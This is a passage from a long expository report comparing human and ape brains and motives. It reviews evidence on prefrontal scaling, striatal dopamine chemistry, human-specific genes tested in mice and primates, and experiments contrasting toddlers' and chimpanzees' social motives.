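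Smaers and colleagues object that the callosum shortcut cuts off more of the prefrontal cortex in humans than in other primates. It does so in Donahue and colleagues' volumes, and therefore understates the human share, but this bias can't account for the whole dispute. Compared with their narrower cell-layer boundary, the shortcut misses 26% of the prefrontal cortex in humans, 20% in chimpanzees and 24% in macaques, which is a small bias. Compared with a broader boundary that adds some neighboring areas involved in thinking, it misses 41% in humans and 30% in macaques.

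Smaers and colleagues argue that researchers should compare the prefrontal cortex with the areas that supply it with information. Comparing it with the rest of the cortex can hide a real expansion, because the rest includes other association areas that have also grown. Even when they used the rest of the cortex, they found strong evidence of expansion in Brodmann's data (p = 0.007) and borderline evidence in their own gray-matter data (p = 0.061). These analyses allowed great apes and humans to fall on separate regression lines. With few large-brained species in the sample, a sudden jump can look much like a single steeper line, so it is still hard to tell which description is right.

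In *Proportional versus relative size as metrics in human brain evolution*, a reply to Donahue and colleagues, Barton and Montgomery accept that the prefrontal share rises from macaque to chimpanzee to human but dispute what the rise means. The white matter in front of the corpus callosum makes up 5% of the total in macaques, 7% in chimpanzees and 12% in humans. Larger brains may need disproportionately more white matter just to keep distant regions connected. If that explains the rise, the prefrontal cortex could occupy more of the brain without having more influence over it.

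The human prefrontal cortex is about 4.5 times as large as the chimpanzee's, but most of that difference comes from growth of the whole cortex, which is 3.8 times as large. The prefrontal share of the cortex is only 1.2 times as large, so the disputed part of the difference is fairly small. Chimpanzees also inherited any expansion that happened in the common ancestor of the great apes, so that expansion can't explain why they and humans want different things.

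It is also unclear whether a larger prefrontal cortex would change motives. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network*, which mapped human brains onto chimpanzee brains, also found a larger prefrontal cortex in humans and linked it to planning, decision-making and the regulation of behavior, which are mostly abilities rather than motives. A chimpanzee that eats its food at once and a person who saves some for tomorrow may want the food equally. Still, better planning could give a person new long-term goals, so learned motives might change considerably even if innate drives stayed the same.

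### The striatum, amygdala and hypothalamus

Deeper structures are more directly connected to motives. The striatum, whose main parts are the caudate, the putamen and the nucleus accumbens, helps animals learn from reward and choose between actions. *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees* (Blostein, Devenyi and colleagues, 2026) compared an average brain scan from five people with an average scan from 216 chimpanzees. The whole human brain was 3.71 times as large, but the striatum was only 1.97 times as large, the left thalamus 2.13 times, and the right globus pallidus, which passes on signals from the striatum, 1.52 times.

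The striatum takes up only about half as large a share of brain volume in humans as in chimpanzees. Estimates from neuron numbers suggest a much more uniform change, with only a modest shift between the cortex and the rest of the brain. Both can be true because the human cortex seems to have gained much of its volume through more space between neurons. How uniform the step from ape to human looks therefore depends on whether one counts neurons or measures volume.

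The striatum also grew unevenly. The human caudate was 2.34 times the size of the chimpanzee's, but the putamen only 1.76 times. The caudate is part of two circuits that begin and end in the prefrontal cortex, whereas anatomists have traditionally linked the putamen to movement of the limbs and trunk. The caudate may have grown more because the cortical areas connected to it did. Its growth could also follow a scaling pattern common to primates. Blostein and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with chimpanzees alone can't fully account for scaling, and earlier work on primates found that the neocortex grows faster with brain size than the striatum does.

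Blostein and colleagues also looked for links between anatomy and behavior, using brain scans and tests of thinking, emotion and movement from several hundred young adults. One pattern of variation in surface area was associated mainly with negative emotions such as anger. In the thalamus, the parts most involved in this pattern tended to differ less between humans and chimpanzees (r = −0.40). The correlation was weaker in the globus pallidus (r = −0.13) and not significant in the striatum. The researchers conclude that evolution has conserved regions linked to emotion more than regions linked to higher cognition.

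This only weakly supports the idea that humans kept much of the emotional equipment of apes while their capacity to learn and reason grew. The pattern accounts for only 7% of the shared variation between surface area and behavior. It also describes differences among people, so it does not show that an angry chimpanzee uses the same patch of thalamus as an angry person. Even regions with the same shape can have different cells.

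Blostein and colleagues did not compare the amygdala or the hypothalamus, and their scans would have given noisier results for small structures. The amygdala, a cluster of nuclei in the temporal lobe, helps animals learn what is dangerous or important, including in their dealings with each other. The review *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* lists the selective enlargement of some subcortical nuclei among the changes in human evolution. Nicole Barger and colleagues reported that the amygdala's lateral nucleus, for example, has more neurons in humans than the pattern in other primates predicts. This nucleus receives much of the amygdala's input from the cortex and the senses.

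That finding is a better candidate for reorganization than the size of the striatum, because it is based on a comparison between humans and a prediction and is specific to one nucleus. Its implications for motives are less clear. A larger nucleus for receiving information from the cortex might let people attach fear or interest to more complicated things, such as a colleague's tone of voice, without changing what the amygdala treats as bad in itself. The amygdala's size is also an incomplete guide to temperament, since the amygdalae of chimpanzees and bonobos differ in their supply of serotonin.

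The hypothalamus, at the center of Byrnes's steering subsystem, matters most to the claim about innate drives, but the neuron counts don't isolate it either. Knowing its overall volume wouldn't help much, because it consists of many small groups of cells with different jobs, and a group that promotes bonding could double in size while a neighbor shrank. To learn whether human drives have changed, researchers would need to compare its cell types, their receptors and their connections, preferably in several apes.

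### Chemical differences in the striatum

Hirter, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *The Nucleus Accumbens and Ventral Pallidum Exhibit Greater Dopaminergic Innervation in Humans*, measured the density of dopamine fibers in two regions closely involved in reward. They stained the tissue for tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme that neurons need to make dopamine. Both regions had significantly denser fibers in humans than in great apes or monkeys.

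Three years earlier, a team led by the anthropologists Mary Ann Raghanti and Owen Lovejoy had compared a wider range of chemicals in the striatum. Scientific American reported that they used brain tissue from humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, baboons and other monkeys. Humans had more dopamine and less acetylcholine, another signaling chemical, than the apes and monkeys did. Kent State University's *Dramatic Change in Brain Chemistry May Have Initiated Human Evolution* describes the levels of the two as essentially reversed in humans. Serotonin and neuropeptide Y, a small protein that affects appetite among other things, were elevated in both humans and great apes.

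Sousa, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular and cellular reorganization of neural circuits in the human lineage*, measured which genes were active in 16 brain regions of adult humans, chimpanzees and macaques. The striatum had the most genes whose activity was distinctively human, and those with higher activity included some for enzymes that make dopamine. The researchers traced part of this difference to a rare type of interneuron, a cell that connects only to nearby neurons, in which the genes for making dopamine are active. These interneurons were more common in the human striatum than in that of African apes, and humans also had them in the neocortex, where the apes had none.

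Researchers often identify these cells by the gene for tyrosine hydroxylase, but different species may use that gene in different cells. *Conservation, alteration, and redistribution of mammalian striatal interneurons* argues that the mouse cells with this label are modified versions of a class that primates have under another label, not counterparts of the primate cells with the same label. *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum* also found cells of both labels in bats. Evolution seems to work largely by changing what existing classes of cells do and where they settle. The human cells might therefore be an existing type with altered chemistry rather than a new type, though either would count as reorganization. How much dopamine they add is also uncertain, since they are rare and most of the striatum's dopamine comes from fibers that originate in the midbrain.

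There are too few species to fit a reliable scaling line, but a rough comparison suggests that brain size alone does not explain these chemical differences. The chimpanzee cortex is 3.9 times as large as the macaque's, and the human cortex is 3.8 times as large as the chimpanzee's. If growth of this kind raised dopamine in the striatum, chimpanzees should exceed monkeys by about as much as humans exceed chimpanzees. Raghanti's team instead found a profile that was unique to humans. Size could still be the explanation if the chemistry changes only above a threshold that the human brain alone has crossed, but there is no independent evidence for such a threshold.

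In the cortex, the chemical changes came at a different point in evolution. Raghanti, Edler and colleagues (2014), in *Humans and great apes share increased neocortical neuropeptide Y innervation*, examined 46 brains, seven from humans, 11 from chimpanzees and gorillas, and 28 from monkeys. They divided fiber length by the number of neurons so that species with sparser neurons would not look poor in fibers. Humans and great apes both had more neuropeptide Y fibers per neuron than monkeys. The group's earlier studies found that humans and chimpanzees also have a richer supply of dopamine and serotonin than macaques in the prefrontal cortex, but not in the motor cortex.

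The supply of dopamine to the prefrontal cortex rose between monkeys and chimpanzees, while the supply to the striatum rose between apes and humans. The two brain enlargements were nearly the same in proportion, but the chemical changes differed. This is easier to explain if evolution altered particular circuits at particular times than if brain chemistry changed with size. It also weakens the argument from apes, because the change in the striatum might have produced a gap in motives without any enlargement.

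### How dopamine contributes to learning

More dopamine in humans than in apes would not by itself show that humans enjoy things more, although popular accounts often treat dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical. *Functional Constructivism Approach to Multilevel Nature of Bio-Behavioral Diversity* points out that unpleasant events can raise dopamine activity in the pathway to the cortex more than pleasant ones do. Many neuroscientists also distinguish wanting something from liking it, and link dopamine more closely to wanting.

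The standard account of dopamine's role in learning grew out of Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys in the 1990s. When a monkey unexpectedly gets a drop of juice, its dopamine neurons fire in a short burst. Once the monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, the burst comes with the light, and the juice causes none. If the light comes on and no juice follows, the neurons go briefly quiet. The signal therefore tracks the difference between the reward that the monkey gets and the reward that it expected. The simplest mathematical version is

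δ = r − V, followed by V ← V + α·δ,

where r is the reward, V is the expected reward, δ is the prediction error and α is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the animal corrects each time. With a reward worth 10 and a learning rate of 0.2, the expectation rises from 0 to 2, then 3.6, then 4.9, and gradually approaches 10.

In this model, extra dopamine might raise the learning rate. At a rate of 0.4, the expectation goes from 0 to 4, then 6.4, then 7.8. The animal learns faster but still ends up valuing the juice at 10, so this would be a change in ability. Extra dopamine might instead occur because the brain treats something as a larger reward to begin with. If evolution doubled the reward that a person gets from a friend's approval, the expectation would settle at twice the old value, and the person would work harder for approval. That would be a change in innate drive. In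 Byrnes's terms, the steering subsystem sets the size of the reward, while most of the learning happens in the striatum and cortex. A dense network of dopamine fibers in the striatum is compatible with either change.

There is also a possibility between these two, because chemistry can alter motives without changing the circuits for hunger, sex or affection. Suppose a reward worth 10 comes half the time. An animal that learns equally from good and bad surprises will come to expect about 5. An animal that learns twice as much from the good ones will come to expect about 6.7, and may choose the gamble over a guaranteed reward of 6, even though its drives haven't changed. Similarly, drugs that imitate dopamine lead some patients with Parkinson's disease to gamble compulsively.

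### The step from chemistry to motives

There is strong evidence that the dopamine system differs between humans and chimpanzees, but the effect of this difference on motives is mostly conjecture. Some writers still draw conclusions about human nature directly from findings in brain tissue. *Our evolved unique pleasure circuit makes humans different from apes* uses Sousa and colleagues' findings to argue that animal studies are a poor guide to human pleasure. It quotes the senior researcher, Nenad Sestan, as saying that humans have evolved a different dopamine system from that of chimpanzees.

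Raghanti and Lovejoy hypothesize more specifically that high dopamine and low acetylcholine made early human ancestors more responsive to each other and less territorial. They suggest that females then chose sociable males who provided for them, which favored monogamy and eventually helped language and empathy evolve. In their view, this could have happened before the brain grew much. If they are right, the human case is a clear example of motives changing without brain enlargement. But comparisons of living species show only that the chemistry changed at some point after the human and chimpanzee lineages separated, not whether it changed before, during or after the brain's enlargement.

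The same chemicals also have many other functions. *Striatonigrostriatal Spirals in Addiction* reports that animals need both dopamine and acetylcholine in the striatum to start moving. It also describes a proposal that acetylcholine switches dopamine between signaling for learning and prompting action. *Cognitive engagement induces area-specific fingerprints of dopamine, acetylcholine, serotonin, glutamate and GABA* found that dopamine in the front of the striatum rose when subjects worked on a mental task. Blostein and colleagues link the human striatum to language because the putamen, which is part of it, is active in reading and speech. Humans make finer movements with their hands and mouths than other apes do, and they have far more to learn. Either difference could have favored more dopamine in the striatum, even if a change in motives brought no advantage.

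The location of the increase helps a little in choosing between these explanations. If the increase served only speech and skilled movement, it should appear mainly in the parts of the striatum that control movement. Hirter and colleagues also found it in the nucleus accumbens, which is more involved in reward. This makes some effect on motivation more likely, but it does not show what people came to want more, or whether they simply learn faster what is worth wanting.

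Dead tissue has further limits. Brain banks and zoos supply whatever brains become available, so the individuals differ in more than species. In Raghanti and colleagues' 2014 sample, the humans were 40 to 56 years old, while the apes were 13 to 55 and came from zoos and research institutions. Age, illness and years in captivity might all affect brain chemistry. These factors are unlikely to fully explain a large difference that appears in several studies with different methods, but they make its exact size uncertain. Preserved tissue also can't show when a neuron released dopamine, and the prediction-error account depends on that timing.

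Humans differ from apes in striatal chemistry, language, length of childhood, cooking and brain size all at once, so comparing the two can't show which difference caused which. Comparing individuals within a species would be more informative. Lovejoy and Raghanti planned to examine the brains of apes whose behavior had been recorded in life, and they expected more dopamine in the more monogamous primates and more acetylcholine in the more aggressive and territorial ones. If chimpanzees with more dopamine in the striatum turned out to be more sociable than others with brains of the same size, the evidence linking striatal chemistry to motives would no longer depend on humans alone.

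## Human-specific genetic changes and their effects on the brain

Genetic experiments can test causes more directly than comparisons of brain tissue can. Researchers put one human genetic change into an animal, or remove it from human cells, and observe the effects. If some human mutations enlarge the brain while others alter its chemistry, then brain growth and new motives may have had separate origins, even though both arose in the same lineage.

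Some of the best-studied mutations make the fetal brain produce more neurons. Others change how neurons connect, and a few alter deeper structures involved in reward and movement. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (2026) lists NOTCH2NL, ARHGAP11B, TBC1D3 and CROCCP2 among the genes that add neurons, and SRGAP2C among those that affect synapses. There are probably more such genes. Florio, Heide and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes*, found 15 genes that only humans have and that are especially active in the cells that build the cortex. Of all these changes, only adding neurons resembles enlarging an emulation.

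### Genes that add neurons

The cortex gets its neurons from progenitor cells, which multiply in the fetus. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024) describes the usual sequence. A stem cell of the kind known as radial glia divides into another radial glial cell and a basal progenitor, which can divide further before its descendants become neurons. A simplified formula for the number of neurons, N, is

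N = P·2^k·m,

where P is the number of founding progenitors, k is the number of rounds in which every progenitor splits into two more, and m is the number of neurons that each one eventually yields. One extra round doubles the number of neurons, and about 1.6 extra rounds would treble it. Real development is less tidy, but a small change in the timing of cell division can greatly enlarge a cortex without introducing any new type of cell.

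In the formula, NOTCH2NL mainly increases k. It is a shortened copy of a gene for Notch, a receptor that keeps progenitors from turning into neurons while it is active. The protein DLL1 can inhibit the Notch receptors on its own cell. The NOTCH2NL protein interferes with DLL1, so Notch stays more active and the cell keeps dividing. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* reports that extra NOTCH2NL had this effect in mouse embryos and in human organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Without the gene, progenitors turned into neurons too early and produced fewer of them. Missing copies of NOTCH2NL can give people abnormally small heads, and extra copies can give them abnormally large ones, although these mutations usually affect neighboring genes too.

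ARHGAP11B mainly increases m by making basal progenitors multiply. *Genetically modified non-human primate fetuses as models* (Heide and Huttner, 2020) reports that the gene arose about 5 million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. A single-letter change in its DNA gave its protein a new ending of 47 amino acids, which the protein needs to function. *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* reports that the protein works in mitochondria and shifts the progenitors' metabolism toward breaking down the amino acid glutamine.

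Researchers first made the gene ARHGAP11B highly active in mouse embryos, which then produced more basal progenitors. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* recounts that the cortex, which is normally smooth in mice, also folded in half of the cases. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) found that the gene made ferret brains produce neurons for longer, as described in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*. Heide, Huttner and their collaborators then made marmoset fetuses in which the gene was about as active as in a human fetus. *Human gene triggers bigger brain in monkeys*, from Progress Educational Trust, reports that the gene was active in the cortex of five of the seven fetuses, and that the cortex in those five was folded and larger than normal.

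Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, compared humans with apes more directly. Adding ARHGAP11B to chimpanzee organoids increased their basal progenitors. Removing the gene from human organoids, or blocking its protein, reduced the progenitors to the chimpanzee level, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Human specific gene involves in neocortical expansion during evolution* (2022).

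The gene can't have enlarged the human brain on its own. *Australopithecus* lived well after the duplication, but its estimated neuron count was still within the range of living apes. The single-letter change may have come much later than the duplication, or the gene may have needed other mutations before it had much effect.

ARHGAP11B also enlarges the cortex unevenly. The fetal brain makes deep-layer neurons first and upper-layer neurons later, when basal progenitors produce most of the new neurons. Extra basal progenitors therefore add mainly upper-layer neurons, and Heide and Huttner's marmosets had more of these. Upper-layer neurons connect mostly with other parts of the cortex, while deep-layer neurons send most of the fibers that reach the structures below. An animal with this mutation might therefore have many more connections within its cortex, but its cortex would have only slightly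 more influence over the hypothalamus and brainstem. The mutation is thus a poor candidate for causing the kind of growth in which a larger cortex overrides older drives by sending more connections to the structures below.

### A larger cortex and a calmer mouse

The marmosets could have shown whether a primate with a larger cortex wants different things, but the researchers ended all the pregnancies about two-thirds of the way through. Heide and Huttner explain that the effects on behavior might have been unpredictable and that the animals might have suffered, for instance from seizures. The behavioral evidence therefore comes from mice.

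Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice*, bred mice with a natural level of the gene's activity and found that, as adults, they still had a larger cortex with more upper-layer neurons. The Max Planck Society's *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter* (2021) describes the behavioral tests. In one, mice lived in a cage with water bottles in the corners. The researchers then limited the water to one corner and moved it every day in a pattern that the mice could learn. Mice with the human gene made fewer mistakes than ordinary mice. This gain in ability is roughly what one would expect from extra cortex.

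The mice were also tested in an arena with a brightly lit center. Ordinary mice soon moved to the edge, while those with the human gene stayed in the center longer, which researchers interpret as lower anxiety. Mice seem to be born averse to bright, open places, so this result looks more like a change in motive. It is some evidence that brain size affects what an animal wants.

It is weak evidence, though, because a larger cortex isn't the only possible cause. The gene might have affected cells elsewhere in the brain. Mice that learn faster might also discover sooner that the arena is safe, even if their aversion were unchanged. Xing and colleagues credit the larger cortex with some of the behavioral changes and give memory as their example, so the cause of the lower anxiety remains unclear.

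### SRGAP2C and the number of connections

SRGAP2C, a human-specific copy of the gene SRGAP2A, arose 2 to 3 million years ago, before most of the growth in human brain volume. SRGAP2A makes a protein that limits the number of synapses on cortical neurons and helps those synapses mature. The protein made by SRGAP2C binds to the SRGAP2A protein and disables it, as Schmidt, Kupferman and colleagues (2019) describe in *The human-specific paralogs SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C differentially modulate SRGAP2A-dependent synaptic development*. The neurons end up with more synapses, and these take longer to mature, as is typical of human cortical neurons. Slower maturation may give experience more time to shape the connections, which would fit the theory that humans differ from apes mainly in what they learn.

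In *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function*, Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues (2021) put the human gene into mice and traced the inputs to single neurons with a modified rabies virus, which travels backward from a neuron to the cells that send it signals. The altered neurons received more connections from other parts of the cortex but no more from the structures below it, so here too the gene mainly increased connections within the cortex.

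The researchers then trained 20 ordinary mice and 18 with the human gene to distinguish two rough textures with their whiskers and lick to the left or right for water. After 50 daily sessions, about 90% of the mice with the human gene had reached 75% correct, compared with 60% of the ordinary mice. Few of these experiments check a drive as well as an ability, but this one also measured how much the mice drank. The two groups drank the same amount, which suggests that the gene improved the mice's ability without increasing their thirst, which would have made them try harder.

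A later experiment complicates this. Bramati (2026), in *Humanization of SRGAP2C expression in cortical circuits improves learning*, trained mice to associate a touch on the whiskers with a drop of water. Mice with the human gene had a stronger drive to lick. They learned the association sooner but also earned more timeouts, the punishment for licking at the wrong moment. Bramati interprets this as a change of learning strategy, in which the mice lick more to gather information even though this brings more punishment. But a mouse would behave the same way if timeouts bothered it less or if it cared more about the water, and it might learn faster just because it tried more often. Researchers could test these explanations by varying the size of the drop and the length of the timeout.

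The division between genes that add neurons and genes that change connections is also less clear than it looks in mice. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* reports that monkeys with SRGAP2C had slower-maturing synapses, as expected, but also more neurons in the deep layers of the cortex and more flexible hands. If human ancestors also gained deep-layer neurons from this gene, it may have strengthened the cortex's output to the rest of the brain, an effect not seen in the mice.

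### FOXP2, dopamine and exploration

FOXP2 became famous because people with only one working copy have trouble with the rapid movements of speech. The human protein differs from the chimpanzee's by two amino acids, and the mouse's differs from the chimpanzee's by one. *Ultrasonic vocalizations in mouse models for speech and socio-cognitive disorders* describes the difference between mouse and chimpanzee as minor enough for an ordinary mouse to represent the ancestral state. Giving a mouse the two human amino acids is therefore a fairly direct test of what the human change does.

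*A Humanized Version of Foxp2 Affects Cortico-Basal Ganglia Circuits in Mice* (Enard et al., 2009) describes mice bred to carry the human version of the Foxp2 gene. These mice explored less than ordinary mice and had less dopamine in the brain. In the striatum, the most common type of neuron had longer branches, and its synapses changed more readily with use. *The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences* reports that the human version didn't affect serotonin or two other common signaling chemicals, so the effect on dopamine was fairly specific.

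The review *FOXP2* reports that reduced exploration was the only significant difference in mice with the humanized gene, out of almost 300 measures of the body and behavior. At the usual 5% threshold, 300 comparisons should produce about 15 false positives by chance, so a single difference would mean little by itself. But National Geographic's *Scientists "humanise" Foxp2 gene in mice to probe origins of human language* reports that mice with only one working copy of the gene differed in the opposite direction, with more exploration, more dopamine and shorter branches on their neurons. Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

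A mouse that explores less may be less curious or more cautious, and either would be a change in motive. It may also just be slower to start moving, since the striatum helps control movement. Whatever the cause, the human form of FOXP2 altered a circuit involved in reward and habit, and the results contain no evidence that it did so by enlarging the brain.

The dopamine result also doesn't fit a simple account of human evolution, because the human form of FOXP2 lowers dopamine in mice, while humans have more dopamine in the striatum than other apes. Either other mutations more than made up for the decrease, or the gene has a different effect in primates.

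### A change since the Neanderthals

Some mutations spread after the human brain had reached roughly its present size. One of them changed ADSL, an enzyme that helps cells make purines, which are used in DNA and other molecules. Almost everyone alive today has a less stable form of the enzyme than Neanderthals had. Ju, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The activity and expression of adenylosuccinate lyase were reduced*, gave mice the modern form. The chemical that the enzyme normally processes built up throughout the upper brain, including the striatum, the amygdala and the region around the hypothalamus.

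The researchers kept altered and ordinary mice of the same sex together in cages that recorded each visit to the water. Over 12 days they cut access to water from 12 hours a night to three. At first the two kinds of mice behaved alike. As water became scarcer, the altered females began to reach it first, making 1.8 times as many of the first five visits as their ordinary cagemates. When only one corner had water, they made 2.8 times as many of the first 20 visits. The males showed no such difference.

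The other tests count against some explanations for this. The altered females weren't stronger or faster, and they won no more often when two mice met head-on in a narrow tube, a standard test of dominance. Both kinds of mice had learned to use the water corners equally quickly. The altered females may have wanted the water more, because they were thirstier or because scarcity affected them more strongly. They may also have been quicker to learn that a sound and lights announced the water, which would be a difference in ability rather than motive. If the mutation did affect what people want, brain size would not explain the effect, because Neanderthals had about as many neurons as modern humans, according to estimates from skulls.

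Some of these changes do not bear on motives. NOVA1, a protein that helps cells edit their genetic messages, also has a form found in almost all modern humans but not in Neanderthals. *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (2025) found that the human form changed mice's calls but not their ratio of brain weight to body weight. The mice may still have the same reasons for calling.

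### Regulatory DNA

Many human-specific genetic changes affect when and where genes are active without changing the proteins they encode. Geneticists have identified about 3,000 human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that are nearly the same across other mammals but changed quickly in humans. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (Tan, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96% of them lie outside the parts of genes that specify proteins.

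One of these regions, HARE5, has only four human-specific changes, and its human version gives mice a larger cortex with more excitatory neurons. Debra Silver, who led the latest work on it, told SciTechDaily that "the changes we are seeing are subtle". Because HARE5 and ARHGAP11B enlarge the cortex through different genetic changes, comparing the mice could help explain why the ARHGAP11B mice are less anxious. If the HARE5 mice also lingered in the lit center of an arena, cortex size would seem a more likely cause than a side effect of one gene, and the reverse if they hurried to the edge.

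Tan and colleagues studied another region, HAR123, which has nine differences between humans and chimpanzees. In human stem cells, the human version was better than the chimpanzee version at producing neural progenitors, and led to a different ratio of neurons to supporting cells. Mice without HAR123 were worse at adapting when a task changed. The researchers had deleted a sequence that mice normally have, so this result shows what HAR123 does in mice but not whether the human version made thinking more flexible.

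Single regulatory changes may often have effects too small to detect. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* (2026) compared the human and chimpanzee versions of two regulatory sequences in human organoids. The chimpanzee versions produced slightly less gene activity, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If human motives diverged through hundreds of changes like these, experiments that test one at a time would probably fail to detect the cause.

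### Williams syndrome and the leverage of a few genes

A small number of genes can have a large effect on human social behavior, as Williams syndrome shows. People with the syndrome are missing one of the usual two copies of a short stretch of chromosome 7, which contains about 25 of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes. Their brains are somewhat smaller than average, and most have a mild or moderate intellectual disability. They are also strikingly drawn to other people. Children with the syndrome readily approach strangers, and parents often have to teach them the caution that other children seem to learn on their own.

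People with Williams syndrome have small brains, but this is unlikely to explain why they are unusually friendly to strangers. Many healthy people have brains just as small without being unusually friendly. And if humans had become more sociable than apes simply because their brains grew, a smaller brain should make a person less sociable, but people with Williams syndrome are more sociable.

They may be friendlier because they find company more rewarding, which would be a difference in motive, or because they are worse at recognizing untrustworthy people or restraining impulses, which would be differences in ability. General fearlessness doesn't explain their friendliness, since many of them are very anxious about other things, such as loud noises. The deletion also causes a disorder and was not a step in human evolution, so it doesn't identify the mutations that made humans different from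 apes.

If losing one copy of about 25 genes can alter social behavior this much, six or seven million years of mutation could have moved human motives far from those of apes without any contribution from brain size. This supports using a high probability in the earlier Bayesian calculation for a gap in motives even if brain size has no effect.

### Growth without other changes

The experiments with ARHGAP11B show that one mutation can enlarge a cortex without changes in FOXP2, ADSL or any other human gene. Evolution could therefore have changed size and motives separately, but growth can have side effects. *TSC tunes progenitor balance and upper-layer neuron generation in neocortex* (2025) found that deleting the TSC proteins during development produced more upper-layer neurons but also abnormal connections. Humans have regulatory changes that lower the same proteins, presumably by much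 less than a deletion does. Researchers who study these genes look mostly at the cortex, so they could easily miss a modest change in the hypothalamus.

Mice are a particularly doubtful guide to how a larger cortex affects motives. The ratio of cortical neurons to neurons in older brain structures is much lower in rodents than in humans, so a cortical mutation may influence a mouse's drives much less than a primate's. Each human mutation also appeared in a brain that already had the earlier ones, whereas a laboratory mouse gets only one of them, and its lineage split from ours some 90 million years ago.

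Better measurements of motive would still help. Psychologists often measure how much an animal wants something by making it press a lever for each reward and raising the number of presses required until it gives up. Even a dull mouse can press a lever, so the stopping point depends more on wanting than on ability. Researchers could use this test to compare how hard ARHGAP11B mice and ordinary mice work for food, water, warmth and the company of other mice. If the mice with more cortex gave up at the same points as ordinary mice for all four rewards, that would be good evidence that cortical growth can leave drives unchanged, at least in mice.

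## How human and ape motives differ in experiments

The second premise of the argument from apes is that humans do not share the motives of apes. People and apes do want many of the same things. Both seek food, mates and safety, care for their young, try to stay with their group and retaliate against attackers. Michael Tomasello is a psychologist whose group at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig ran many of the experiments that compare young children with other great apes. His review of such experiments, *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans and Other Great Apes* (2023), concludes that the main difference is that humans have extra motives for cooperating. Other primatologists, notably Frans de Waal, have argued that such work underrates apes.

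### Four groups of social motives

Tomasello sorts the extra motives into four groups according to whose interests come first. In the group he labels "you > me", people put someone else's interests ahead of their own out of sympathy. In one experiment, children and chimpanzees could point to a hidden tool. Both pointed when an adult would use the tool to get them a reward, but only the children pointed reliably when the adult would keep the reward.

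The label "you = me" covers fairness and mutual respect. Researchers had pairs of children and pairs of chimpanzees work together for food, then arranged for one partner to end up with most of it. The lucky children tended to hand over just enough to make the shares equal, but the lucky chimpanzees did not.

"We > me" refers to commitment to a joint activity and the guilt or resentment people feel when someone breaks that commitment. A young child who already has her reward often keeps working until her partner has one too, whereas a chimpanzee stops once it has its own.

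The last group of motives, "WE > me", concerns loyalty to a whole cultural group, including members a person has never met. Young children shared more and stole less when someone was watching, but chimpanzees behaved the same either way. In another experiment, two-year-olds and apes learned to get a reward out of a device and then saw three of their own kind use a different method. Most of the children switched, although their old method worked just as well, but the apes kept to theirs. Tomasello divides these motives into wanting to belong, wanting to uphold the group's standards and one's own reputation, and favoring members over outsiders, who might therefore find humans no nicer than apes.

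### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Some of these differences in motive could come from differences in ability. A chimpanzee can't care about its reputation if it doesn't grasp that others form opinions of it. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from a care center in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each completed 16 tasks over three to five hours. The physical tasks tested their understanding of space, quantities and causes, for example by having them keep track of a reward after someone moved it. The social tasks tested how well they learned by watching, communicated, and worked out what someone else was looking at or trying to do.

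The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical trials right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the two ape species only 33% to 36%. The study tested whether humans simply have more general intelligence, which would have given the children a similar lead on both kinds of task. Although a child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's, the chimpanzees did better than the children at adding quantities and at using a stick to reach a reward.

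The social scores probably exaggerate the difference somewhat. A human tested every participant, so only the children were dealing with their own species, and they had a parent in the room. The children were about two and a half, while the chimpanzees averaged ten, so the two groups' similar scores on physical tasks will not last as the children grow up. The tests measured skills, not motives, though the two may be connected, since a child who cares what adults are looking at will get a lot of practice at following their gaze.

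Humans don't simply have more self-control, either. Alexandra Rosati and colleagues (2007) offered chimpanzees and people a choice between a little food immediately and more food after a short delay, and the chimpanzees waited more often than the people. The people may not have cared much about a few extra snacks, and they were more willing to wait for money, so the result doesn't show that chimpanzees are generally more patient. But if apes can restrain themselves this well when food is at stake, human generosity is hard to explain as ape motives under tighter control.

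### Unwilling or unable to help

In experiments on helping, ability and motive combine roughly as follows:

P(helps) = P(understands) × P(wants to help, if it understands).

A chimpanzee that helps in 20% of trials may understand the situation every time but want to help in only a fifth of cases. It could also understand only a quarter of the time and want to help in 80% of those cases. The number of helpful acts would be the same, so researchers can't use it alone to determine whether the animal is mostly indifferent or is usually willing to help but often doesn't understand the situation.

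In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) presented 24 infants, all 18 months old, with ten situations in which a man had trouble doing something. For example, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, or bumped into a closed cabinet with his hands full. In the control for the marker situation, he threw the marker down on purpose, so an infant who just liked picking things up would do so in both versions. The infants helped significantly more than in the control in six of the ten situations, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They usually helped within ten seconds, before the man had looked at them or said anything about his problem.

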